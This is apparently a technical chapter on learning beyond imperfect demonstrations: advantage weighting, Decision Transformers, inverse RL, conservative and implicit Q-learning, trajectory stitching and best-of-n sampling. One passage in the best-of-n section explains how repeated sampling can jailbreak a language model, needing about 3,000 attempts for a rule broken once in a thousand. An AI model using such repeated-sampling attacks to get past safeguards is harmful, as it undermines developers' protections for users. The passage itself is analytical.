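In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) found failed attempts useful for training robots on tasks that people can hardly do by remote control, such as having a two-armed robot carry a plate of loose tomatoes. Operators succeeded at most once in ten tries. Software that adjusted their riskiest commands raised their success rate to between 70% and 90%. With the same software active, policies trained on both successes and failures succeeded 60% to 70% of the time, outperforming policies trained on successes alone. The mixed data included all the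 successes, so the advantage may have come simply from having more data. Song and colleagues also describe other ways to choose robot demonstrations, based on the diversity of their actions or their influence on the trained policy instead of only on success.

Developers of language models filter web text too, but web pages don't come with scores, so they typically use a classifier that rates pages by a proxy for quality, such as resemblance to a trusted collection. Suppose specialists wrote 10% of the pages on a medical question and are right 90% of the time, while everyone else is right 40% of the time. A model that imitates all the pages perfectly is right 45% of the time. If a classifier keeps 80% of the specialists' pages and 10% of the others, a model that imitates the remaining pages perfectly is right 64% of the time, but the developer has discarded 83% of the text. And if the classifier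 has learned to recognise formal prose rather than expertise, it will keep confident, well-written errors and drop correct answers from people who write casually.

### Weighting each action

A filter that judges whole trajectories keeps the blunders in games that ended well and discards the good moves in games that ended badly. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, judge each action separately. Their method first trains a network $V(s)$ to predict the return from each situation. It then trains the policy to maximise

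$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[e^{(R_{s,a}-V(s))/\beta}\,\log \pi(a\mid s)\right],$$

where $R_{s,a}$ is the return that followed the action. Without the exponential this would be ordinary cloning. With it, actions that turned out better than expected count for more, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the difference larger. Peng and colleagues derive the formula by looking for the policy with the highest expected advantage within a KL limit. The answer is the exponential reweighting described earlier, and training a network to imitate that reweighted policy gives the weighted loss.

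At the crossroads, turning right had an advantage of +0.08 and turning left had an advantage of −0.32. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are 2.2 and 0.04, and the share of right turns rises from 80% to 99.5%. Keeping only the trips whose parcels arrived on time would raise the share to only 88%, because half of the left-turn trips also arrived on time.

If $V(s)$ isn't subtracted, a brilliant move in a lost position gets less weight than a careless move in a won one. Peng and colleagues found that skipping the subtraction noticeably lowered performance. They also cap the weights, since a few very large ones can make training unstable.

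Peng and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the policies that produced the data when trained on fixed recordings of simulated robots. But in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, it averaged 34 over nine datasets, while plain cloning averaged more than 46. Chen and colleagues took the 34 from an earlier benchmark study and ran the cloning themselves, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

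### Asking for a good result

Chen and colleagues' own method, the Decision Transformer, keeps every trajectory and tells the network how well each one went. Before each action in the record it inserts the return-to-go, the total reward from that moment to the end:

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

The network learns to predict the next action from the returns-to-go, situations and actions so far. To use the trained network, an engineer requests a high return. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the request, leaving the return still to be earned.

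If the network learns the proportions in the record exactly, its policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s, \hat R) = b(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\hat R\mid s,a)}{P(\hat R\mid s)}.$$

An action becomes more likely if the requested return followed it more often than it followed the average action. Asking for a result that only the top tenth achieved therefore resembles cloning the top tenth, except that the network has also learned from the other nine-tenths. On the robot tasks the two methods averaged within two points of each other. On Breakout, where data was scarce, the Decision Transformer scored 267, compared with 29 for cloning the top tenth and 139 for cloning everything. (The three training runs behind the 267 varied a lot.)

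The returns the system achieved mostly rose and fell with the returns requested. On the game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues got some improvement even when they requested a score higher than any in the training data. This is weak evidence that the system can surpass good demonstrators, because its Seaquest score was only 2.5% of the way from random play to a professional's score. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central limitation of Decision Transformers is difficulty with trajectory stitching, which means joining the good parts of different trajectories.

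A request can also specify a person's skill. If every chess game in the training data begins with the players' ratings, a model can learn how play varies with rating, and a user can ask for a 2000-rated player's moves. Because this selects players instead of results, a perfect model would play like the average 2000-rated player, including typical mistakes. If nobody in the data is rated above 2000, the model has no examples of 2800-rated play, and its response to a request for it depends on how it generalises.

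### When the best results were lucky

All the methods so far treat a good result as evidence of good decisions, but in games and tasks that involve chance, some of the best results are due to luck.

In the example with 1,000 demonstrations, suppose half of the variance in scores comes from the demonstrators' decisions and half from luck. The top tenth still average 67.5, but only half of their 17.5-point lead comes from decisions. A system trained to imitate them makes the same decisions with ordinary luck, so it averages about 58.8. If all the variance comes from luck, training on only the top tenth doesn't raise the system's average score.

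Imitating only the best demonstrations can also do harm. Suppose 500 people take a safe option worth 60 points and another 500 take a gamble that pays 100 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. About 50 of the gamblers win, and they make up the top 5% of the record. A copy of the top 5% always gambles and averages 10 points, while a copy of everybody averages 35. A Decision Transformer asked for 100 points also gambles every time, because only gambling produced that score in the record, but it takes the safe option when asked for 60.

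Advantage weighting solves this problem only if it uses the average result of each action. The gamble's average is 10, so its advantage would be −25 and it would get little weight. But the formula uses the return observed after each individual action, and with a small $\beta$ the few winning gambles outweigh everything else. With $\beta = 10$, the policy gambles 85% of the time. Peng and colleagues reduce the effect of chance in long tasks by replacing part of the observed return with the network's predictions for later situations, but this doesn't help when the gamble's result is immediate.

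Chen and colleagues suggest that when chance affects the outcome, one could condition on a whole distribution of returns instead of a single number. Selecting by chess rating avoids much of the problem, because a rating reflects many games and one opponent's blunder barely changes it.

### Estimating expertise without scores

Often nobody has scored the demonstrations, but the record does show who gave each one. Beliaev and colleagues use these identities to estimate how skilled each demonstrator is. They assume that demonstrator $i$ in situation $s$ follows the best policy $\pi^*$ with probability $\rho_i(s)$ and otherwise picks one of the $|\mathcal{A}|$ available actions at random:

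$$\pi_i(a\mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

The method computes the expertise $\rho_i(s)$, a number between 0 and 1, by comparing a list of the skills the situation needs with a list of the demonstrator's skills. It learns both lists and $\pi^*$ together by searching for the values that make the recorded actions most likely. After training, it uses only $\pi^*$.

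For example, suppose a position has four possible moves, one of them best. A player with an expertise of 0.8 makes the best move 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A player with an expertise of 0.2 makes the best move 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. The method can fit both players' records with one policy that always makes the best move, which is better than either player.

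Beliaev and colleagues tested this with three simulated demonstrators on a sequence of three small games. Each demonstrator was an expert at one game and played the other two almost entirely at random. The best demonstrator scored 0.44, and the learned policy scored 0.70. When the demonstrators played their weaker games well half the time, the policy scored 0.86, below the best demonstrator's 0.90.

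The gains were smaller with human data. On the nut-and-rod task, the method succeeded 66.4% of the time on average across seven mixtures of operators, compared with 61.6% for plain cloning. With the full set of 300 demonstrations, both succeeded 78% of the time. The method also estimated the expertise of chess players in endgames with only kings and pawns. It ranked five groups of players correctly without seeing any ratings, though its estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

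The method relies heavily on the assumption that errors are random. If most players make the same tempting but bad pawn capture, the method will treat the capture as the best move and rate the players who avoid it as less skilled. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on simulated robots, using data that mixed a good policy's actions with those of a partly trained one, whose errors were systematic. The method beat plain cloning in only five of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins.

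Their experiments also indicate how much perfect selection would improve results. They used an established imitation method that trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrators'. On a simulated four-legged robot, the method scored 1,387 when trained on all the demonstrations, about half of which were good, and 5,660 when trained on only the good ones.

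Pan and colleagues' method learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action, and uses these predictions to separate good actions from bad. It can label the good actions as bad and the bad as good, so an expert checked five examples. The system then improved by trial and error, using its estimate of quality as the reward. When the demonstrators varied widely in skill, it did about as well as an imitator trained only on the good data.

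### Learning what the demonstrators wanted

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish learning how an expert solves a task from learning why the expert acts that way. The second approach, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward that explains the behaviour. If it assumes the demonstrators were nearly perfect, the resulting system inherits their limits.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, instead look for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Their method, T-REX, needs only recordings and a ranking of them, without scores or a list of the actions taken. A network assigns a reward $\hat r(s)$ to each situation, and training minimises

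$$-\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \ln \frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}, \qquad \hat R(\tau) = \sum_{s\in\tau}\hat r(s),$$

where $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$ means that demonstration $j$ ranks above demonstration $i$. The loss is low when the better demonstration of each pair has the higher total. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to maximise the learned reward.

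Suppose three demonstrations show a robot walking 10, 20 and 30 metres, ranked from worst to best. A reward for distance explains the ranking and implies that 100 metres would be better still, although no demonstration goes that far.

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues used twelve demonstrations from a partly trained program:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
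| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, though the figures come from the best of three training runs and most of the demonstrations were poor. When trained on recordings of human novices, it beat the best human demonstration in three out of five games. It still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games when the ranking contained mistakes. That ranking came from paid workers, who compared the programs' play in pairs and ordered between 63% and 88% of the pairs correctly.

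A ranking of demonstrations doesn't determine the reward, because any quantity that increases with rank is consistent with it. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won. In Q*bert, the learned reward was a poor predictor of the true scores of better games, yet the policy found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. None of the demonstrations contained this trick, so the huge score in that game may be due more to luck than to an accurate learned reward.

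*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) removes the need for anyone to rank the demonstrations. Its method, D-REX, trains a copy of the demonstrator and makes versions of it that act more and more randomly. It ranks the less random versions higher and passes this ranking to T-REX. This works if randomness makes the behaviour worse, which is plausible for any demonstrator who is clearly better than chance.

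### How much likelier a trajectory can become

If an engineer keeps only a fraction $q$ of the trajectories, each of those becomes $1/q$ times as common in the record. For the top tenth, the factor is ten, which is a KL divergence of $\ln 10 = 2.3$ nats, however long the trajectories are. In Key-to-Door, where $q$ was 3.1%, the factor is 32, which raises the share of successful trajectories from 3.1% to 100%. Asking for a result that a fraction $q$ of the trajectories achieved has the same limit.

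The limit applies to the filtered record, and a policy trained on that record can exceed the limit if chance affects the outcome. Suppose traffic jams occur on half of all days. Every parcel arrives on time on clear days, but on jammed days only the one driver in a thousand who cuts across a playground delivers on time. Keeping only the on-time trips keeps about half the record, so nothing in it becomes more than about twice as common. But every remaining trip on a jammed day crosses the playground, so a policy that copies the remaining trips perfectly will cross it whenever there is a jam, a thousand times as often as the drivers did. To limit this, the engineer has to check the fraction of trips kept in each situation, which is one in a thousand on jammed days.

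Methods that adjust individual actions limit the change in probability at each step, not over the whole trajectory. Under Beliaev and colleagues' formula, no action becomes more than $1/\rho$ times as likely as it was for a demonstrator with expertise $\rho$. If the expertise is 0.9, each action can become about 1.11 times as likely, and a trajectory of 50 actions nearly 200 times as likely.

A policy trained on an extrapolated reward has no such limit. The demonstrations affect it only through the reward, and reinforcement learning may raise the probability of any behaviour that earns a high reward, even if no demonstrator showed it. This made the Q*bert trick possible, but it also allowed T-REX to score zero in Hero, where the best demonstration had scored 13,235.

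## Joining parts of different demonstrations in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a system to seek reward using a fixed record, without new trials. It is better suited than the Decision Transformer to trajectory stitching. It can combine one person's good opening with another person's finish, even if the first person later failed.

Suppose a dataset contains two car trips. One driver goes from A to a junction, C, turns left and reaches a dead end. The other goes from B to C, turns right and reaches the goal, which earns a reward of 1. Neither driver goes from A to the goal, and a filter that keeps only successful trips would delete the only trip that starts at A.

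### How value moves backwards

Value learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, here the return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and making the best choices afterwards. It repeats the Bellman update for every step in the record:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step and $s'$ is the situation it led to. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ and all estimates starting at zero, the two trips give:

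| Step in the record | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At C, turn right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| At C, turn left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From B, drive to C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| From A, drive to C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first round, only the step that reaches the goal gains value. In the second, the update for A uses the best value at C, which is now 1. The driver from A went on to turn left, but this doesn't affect the update, which uses that trip only as evidence that the road from A leads to C. A policy that always takes the highest-value action now drives from A to the goal.

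A cloned policy without memory would already do this half the time. It has seen one left turn and one right turn at C, so it tosses a coin there wherever it came from. (A clone that remembered starting at A would always turn left.)

The example can be extended to 20 junctions in a row between A and the goal, with 21 recorded drivers. The first starts at A and takes the wrong turn at the first junction. Each of the others enters from a side road at a different junction, turns correctly there and goes wrong at the next one, except for the last driver, who reaches the goal. The record therefore contains one correct turn and one wrong turn at every junction. Starting from A, the memoryless clone gets through all 20 with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. Value learning needs 21 rounds of updates to carry the goal's value back to A, after which its policy succeeds every time.

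Taking the maximum is essential. If the update averaged over the recorded actions instead, the value of setting out from A would be the clone's success rate, one in a million. The right turn at the first junction would still have a higher value than the wrong one, but the difference would be far too small for an imprecise network to capture. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, show this in a small U-shaped maze. Their data contained one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones, and a quarter of all moves sent the system to a random place. Averaging produced a poor policy because the values fell to nearly zero away from the goal, while approximating the maximum kept the values close to the true ones.

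### Why untried actions look too good

Taking the maximum over actions also causes the main difficulty. A network that estimates $Q$ gives a number for every action, including actions that nobody in the record took, and nothing in the data corrects its estimates for those actions.

Suppose each situation offers ten equally good actions and the network's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors average zero, but the largest of ten averages about +0.15. The Bellman update takes the highest of the ten estimates, so it passes this error back to the previous situation, where another is added in the same way. After 20 steps the estimate is about 3 points too high, although the goal is worth only 1. In ordinary reinforcement learning the system would try the overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but an offline system can't try actions.

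Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured this overestimation in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using recordings of a simulated hopping robot. Even with a standard precaution, which is to train two networks and use the lower of their estimates, the predicted returns were too high by between 3.7 million and 26 trillion points, depending on the recording.

### Conservative and implicit Q-learning

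Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions that the record doesn't support. In the version that Kumar and colleagues used most, the network minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The last part is the ordinary Bellman update written as a squared error, where $Q_{\text{old}}$ denotes the previous round's estimates. The part multiplied by $\alpha$ is new. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it pushes down the highest values, and the term after it pushes up the values of actions that people took.

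Suppose the network gives left a value of 0 at C, right a value of 1, and driving through a hedge, which nobody tried, a value of 3. The new penalty pushes the hedge's value down with a strength of 0.84 and pushes the values of left and right up with strengths of 0.46 and 0.39. The squared error pulls left and right back towards their recorded results, but the hedge has no recorded result to counter the penalty. Once the hedge's value has dropped, the penalty starts to pull the values of left and right towards each other, so a very large $\alpha$ would turn the policy back into a clone.

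On the hopping robot, CQL's estimates were between 7 and 43 points too low. Underestimates reduce performance somewhat, but they don't steer the policy towards untested actions.

Kostrikov and colleagues' method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), never consults the network about untried actions. It trains a second network, $V(s)$, only on recorded actions, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[w\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\big], \qquad w = \begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } Q(s,a) > V(s)\\ 1-\tau & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

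where $\tau$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions. Nearer to 1, estimates that are too low cost more than estimates that are too high, so $V$ rises towards the value of the best recorded action. The value at C, with one recorded action worth 0 and one worth 1, comes out at exactly $\tau$. Over 20 junctions it shrinks to $\tau^{20}$, which is one in a million for $\tau = 0.5$, 0.12 for 0.9 and 0.82 for 0.99.

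The update for $Q$ then uses $V(s')$ in place of the maximum and minimises $\mathbb{E}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big]$, which fits $Q$ to an ordinary average over whatever happened next. Kostrikov and colleagues separate the two steps so that the method favours good actions without also favouring lucky outcomes. The gamble that misled return filtering keeps its average value of 10, so it ranks below the safe option, which is worth 60.

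IQL gets a policy from these values by cloning the recorded actions, weighting each one exponentially by its advantage, as in advantage-weighted regression. With $\tau = 0.9$ and the weighting that Kostrikov and colleagues used for mazes, a policy that fitted the weighted data exactly at all 20 junctions would reach the goal 29% of the time if it sampled its turns, and every time if it always took the most likely turn.

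### Results in mazes

The usual test of stitching is AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. The recordings, which come from programs, consist of walks between various places. For the medium and large mazes, they contain few or no near-optimal routes from the start to the goal. Kostrikov and colleagues report these scores out of 100 for the mazes, along with average scores on nine sets of recordings of robots that only have to run or hop:

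| | Cloning | Cloning the best 10% | Decision Transformer | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 50 | 57 | 56 | 79 | 75 |
| Medium maze | 0 | 8 | 0 | 57 | 71 |
| Large maze | 0 | 3 | 0 | 15 | 44 |
| Running and hopping | 52 | 74 | 75 | 78 | 77 |

On running and hopping tasks, where many of the recorded trajectories were already close to optimal, selecting the best ones worked nearly as well as learning values. In the larger mazes, selection almost always failed, and a method that averaged over the recorded actions and then improved once on that average also scored close to zero. Kumar and colleagues found that a value learner with no restraint on untried actions scored 0 in all the mazes, worse than cloning.

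The results from human demonstrations are less clear. Kumar and colleagues report that CQL beat cloning when both learned from recordings of people operating a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, by 44 to 34 on one task. Kostrikov and colleagues report a score of 65 for cloning on that task, above both CQL and their own method, which scored 63. Either the later clone was much better tuned or the earlier one was unusually weak, and both explanations make the original comparison less convincing.

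### When learning values beats cloning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) prove in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that if the data come from a perfect expert and nothing is known about the task, no offline method can be relied on to do much better than cloning. All of cloning's errors then arise in situations missing from the data, where a value learner has no information either.

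Value learning gains an advantage over cloning when only a few situations demand precision. A robot crossing an open room can take many routes, but it has to go through the doorway exactly. A value learner can learn from rewards that most routes across the room are fine, while a clone has to reproduce the expert's route everywhere. The advantage disappears on a cliff path, where any wrong step is fatal. Value learning also works better than cloning when the system starts from different places than the expert did.

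The largest gains came from imperfect data. On three robot-arm tasks, cloning a scripted expert succeeded 15% to 33% of the time, and a tuned version of CQL trained on the same data succeeded 24% to 52% of the time. CQL trained on an equal amount of data from a noisy version of the script, including failures, succeeded 86% to 92% of the time. A method that uses rewards can learn from the failures which actions lead off course and avoid them. In the theoretical analysis, the possible loss from cloning grows in proportion to the length of the task, while the loss from value learning on suitably noisy data grows with the square root of the length.

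Much of CQL's advantage over cloning depends on tuning. Untuned CQL often did no better than cloning, and on expert data from the medium maze it scored 21% to cloning's 53%. Tuning is difficult offline because nobody can run the policy to see whether a setting helped, so the researchers relied on signs such as extremely negative value estimates. On data from human experts controlling a robot hand, even tuned CQL did not clearly beat cloning on any of four tasks. It scored 78% to cloning's 71% at hammering and 79% to 86% at opening a door, but both differences are about as large as the variation between training runs.

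### Why sequence models often fail to join trajectories

The Decision Transformer, which takes a requested return as an input, scored zero in the larger mazes. The two trips through C show why. Suppose A also has a road to a small prize worth 0.2, and somebody in the record took it. If we request a return of 1 from A, the network has no example to follow, because no trip from A earned that much. If we request 0.2, it correctly heads for the small prize. A value learner takes the road to C, because the Bellman update gives that road a value of 1. Even if the Decision Transformer reached C, its input would include its start at A, and everyone in the record who came from A to C turned left.

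Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues prove in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) that asking for a return works if outcomes depend almost entirely on the actions and the requested return is reasonably common in the data. The second condition can be very hard to meet. In a version of their example, a player picks one of two machines and presses buttons for up to $H$ turns, and the first wrong button ends the game. The right button gives 1 point on the good machine and half a point on the poor one. The recorded players press the right button only one time in ten on the good machine, but half the time on the poor one.

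Any total that the poor machine can produce is more common among people who chose the poor machine, so a policy asked for that total chooses the poor machine too. Only a total above $H/2$ indicates the good machine, and fewer than one in $10^{H/2}$ recorded games (one in ten billion for 20 turns) reaches such a total. By contrast, a value learner needs only a few examples of each button.

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, study the related case of requesting a destination. They point out that more data may not help. If the drivers from A always turn left, a million more trips still won't include one from A to the goal, and a network trained on starts and destinations that occur together isn't guaranteed to work on a combination missing from its training data. In their experiments, the Decision Transformer and a simpler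 method of the same kind failed on such combinations even with plenty of data.

They also found that standard maze recordings contain some of the combinations that researchers had assumed were missing. AntMaze scores are therefore weaker evidence of stitching than they look. Complete good routes must still have been rare, though, given how badly cloning the best tenth of the recordings did.

Ghugare and colleagues address this by relabelling the data. If the driver from A passes C, and another trip goes from C to the goal, the program can mark the first driver's step from A as a step towards the goal. Relabelling improved the sequence models' success on new combinations by up to 2.5 times. The program has to recognise when two trips passed through nearly the same place, which is easy on a map and harder with camera images.

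More recent work joins segments explicitly or gives sequence models some of the benefits of value learning. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a graph of situations from estimates of how long it takes to get from one to another, and joins segments along it. *ASTRO* (2025) generates new joined trajectories and adds them to the training data. The paper describes this as the first method of its type to make substantial gains on OGBench, a harder benchmark than AntMaze. *QHyer* (2026) conditions a sequence model on learned action values. It includes an illustration from the medium AntMaze in which IQL reaches the goal while another recent sequence model stops in the middle corridor. A single illustration is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the earlier scores.

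Value learning involves a compromise over how long to follow the recorded trajectory before relying on value estimates. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, follow it for several steps. They report better scores than one-step methods, and a guarantee of doing at least as well as the policy that produced the data. Following the record for longer keeps estimates realistic, but it also ties them to what the demonstrators did next, so the estimate for the driver from A again includes the dead end.

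Stitching doesn't need good demonstrators. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained a scheduling system on random schedules. If a schedule has 50 steps with five options at each, random choices would produce one particular best schedule about once in $10^{35}$ attempts, so no real dataset would contain it, but each of its steps could easily appear somewhere in the data. The researchers describe their results as consistent with joining such steps. They also note that if a useful action is missing from the data, a conservative method has no basis for assigning it a high value.

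### Familiar actions, unfamiliar trajectories

Stitching can produce a higher score than any single demonstration. If the road from A to C were also worth 1 point, each driver would have earned 1, and the joined trip would earn 2.

What survives is a support bound on each step. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as $\tau$ approaches 1, IQL's values approach those of the best policy that takes only actions with a positive probability in the record. Every action is then one that somebody took in the same situation. CQL enforces this less strictly. In the simplest setting, its effect is to charge the policy, in each situation it visits, a penalty proportional to

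$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $b$ is the policy that produced the data. The penalty becomes infinite for an action that $b$ never takes. Kumar and colleagues leave a full analysis with deep networks to later work, so in practice an untried action with a badly overrated value might still get through.

Neither method limits whole trajectories as tightly as it limits single actions. Always turning right at a junction where half the drivers did so adds 1 to CQL's penalty. Over 20 such junctions the penalty reaches 20, while the complete route becomes about a million times as likely as it is under the clone.

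The bound can also fail when the record leaves out part of the situation. Suppose the driver from B had a pass for a gate just after C, but the record doesn't mention it. A policy that turns right without the pass gets stuck, even though it copied a driver's action at C. Or suppose one nurse gives a patient a sedative in the evening, and another nurse gives a different patient a strong painkiller at night. Both are routine. If the chart leaves out earlier doses, a system could learn to give both drugs to the same patient, which neither nurse did.

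Recording the full history would prevent this, because nobody in the data gave the painkiller after the sedative. But trajectories with different histories would then never pass through the same situation, so they could not be joined. Language models have this problem because their situation is all the text so far. They can join parts of different texts only by treating different beginnings as equivalent, and the result is sound only if the differences they ignore don't matter.

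## Sampling many answers and keeping the best

Joining parts of different trajectories can produce an unfamiliar trajectory even though each step is familiar. Best-of-$n$ sampling avoids this by choosing among whole outputs. A program draws $n$ outputs from the base policy, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't retrain the policy or edit the outputs, so the base policy generated every answer the program returns.

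If a base policy writes essays whose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 100 essays averages about 75, and the best of 10,000 about 88. A person with time for 100 drafts and a reliable way to choose among them could improve in the same way. A machine can write drafts much faster, so its result depends mostly on how well it can choose among them.

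### When a program can recognise a right answer

In the simplest case, each answer is either right or wrong and a verifier always recognises a right one. Best-of-n then succeeds whenever at least one sample is right. If each sample has a probability $p$ of being right, the earlier formula gives this a probability of

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a policy is right 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of its answers is right is 63% with 100 samples and 95% with 300. For a policy that is right with probability $p$, reaching 95% takes about $3/p$ samples. A majority vote would discard a correct answer that appears only once in 100 samples, but a verifier can pick it out.

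The chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right is called pass@k. Its average over a set of problems, sometimes called coverage, depends on how the successes are spread. Suppose two models are both right 1% of the time on average. The first has a 1% chance on every problem, so its pass@100 is 63%. The second has a 10% chance on a tenth of the problems and no chance on the rest, so its pass@100 is only 10%, and more samples can't raise it. To estimate pass@k for a problem from $N$ samples of which $c$ are right, a researcher can calculate the share of all possible groups of $k$ that contain a right answer:

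$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

Simply putting the observed success rate $c/N$ into the first formula gives too low a figure on average.

Pass@k measures what a perfect verifier could achieve, which may be far more than any available method of choosing an answer achieves. When models voted on answers to questions about Colombian law, for example, the vote missed many questions that at least one of the models got right.

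Real verifiers also accept some wrong answers, so harder problems need stricter verifiers as well as more samples. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the program returns an accepted answer at random. If the policy is right 1% of the time, about half of the accepted answers are wrong, so the program can't succeed more than about 50% of the time, however many samples it draws. With 100 samples it succeeds 44% of the time, compared with 63% with a perfect verifier. If the policy is right only 0.1% of the time, the limit falls to 9%, and raising it to 90% would require a verifier that accepts only one in 9,000 wrong answers.

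The person choosing among the answers may also want something the developer doesn't. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work that used best-of-n to jailbreak language models, which means getting them to break their own rules. If a model breaks a rule once in a thousand attempts, an attacker who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

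### How far the best of n can move from the base policy

Most scorers give a number instead of a verdict. Suppose no two outputs have the same score, and let $u$ be the share of the base policy's outputs that score below a given one, so that $u = 0.99$ is the 99th percentile. For a single sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ samples falls below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so the density of the best sample's percentile is $n u^{n-1}$.

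Three results follow. The first is the win rate, the chance that best-of-n outscores a single fresh sample from the base policy. This is the average of $u$ for the winner:

$$\int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

(Put another way, there are $n+1$ samples, each equally likely to be the best, and best-of-n holds $n$ of them.) The second is the KL divergence from the base policy, which is the average logarithm of the density:

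$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The third is a density-ratio bound. Since $u$ is at most 1, the density $nu^{n-1}$ is at most $n$, so best-of-n makes no output more than $n$ times as likely. The argument used earlier for voting gives the same bound, because best-of-n can return only an output that appears among the $n$ samples. The bound holds for any scorer, including one designed by an adversary, and for whole trajectories of any length.

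For an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, the earlier formula for KL bounds gives the limits in the fourth column:

| Samples | Win rate | KL (nats) | Limit on the event from KL alone | Limit from the density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 1.4 | 15% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 99% | 3.6 | 31% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.9 | 48% | 0.1% |

With 100 samples, the way the program chose its output guarantees that the event happens at most once in 10,000 times, but a safety case based only on the 3.6 nats couldn't rule out the event happening nearly a third of the time.

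Best-of-n also gets almost the highest possible win rate for its KL divergence. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the policy with the highest win rate at each KL divergence. This optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by an exponential function of its score percentile. It beats best-of-n by less than one percentage point, and the gap is largest at $n=2$. In an experiment with a chat model and $n=8$, best-of-n achieved a high win rate while hardly changing the length of the answers. Several methods that train the model to prefer high-scoring answers changed the length more for a similar win rate. Gui and colleagues found that their KL estimates did not reflect these large differences. Best-of-n doesn't need such an estimate, because $n$ alone limits its KL divergence.

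### Outputs that appear more than once

Researchers had long treated the KL formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues show that for language models, whose outputs are separate texts rather than points on a continuous scale, it is only an upper bound. If $F(y)$ is the chance that a sample from the base policy scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores lower, then the exact probability of returning $y$ is

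$$\pi_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

The first term is the chance that no sample beats $y$, and the second removes the cases where every sample is worse. For the perfect copy in the chess position, with a scorer that knows the true value of each move, the formula gives:

| Samples | Winning move | Drawing move | Losing move | Expected reward | Exact KL | $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
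| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 21% | 4% | 0.855 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 3.62 |

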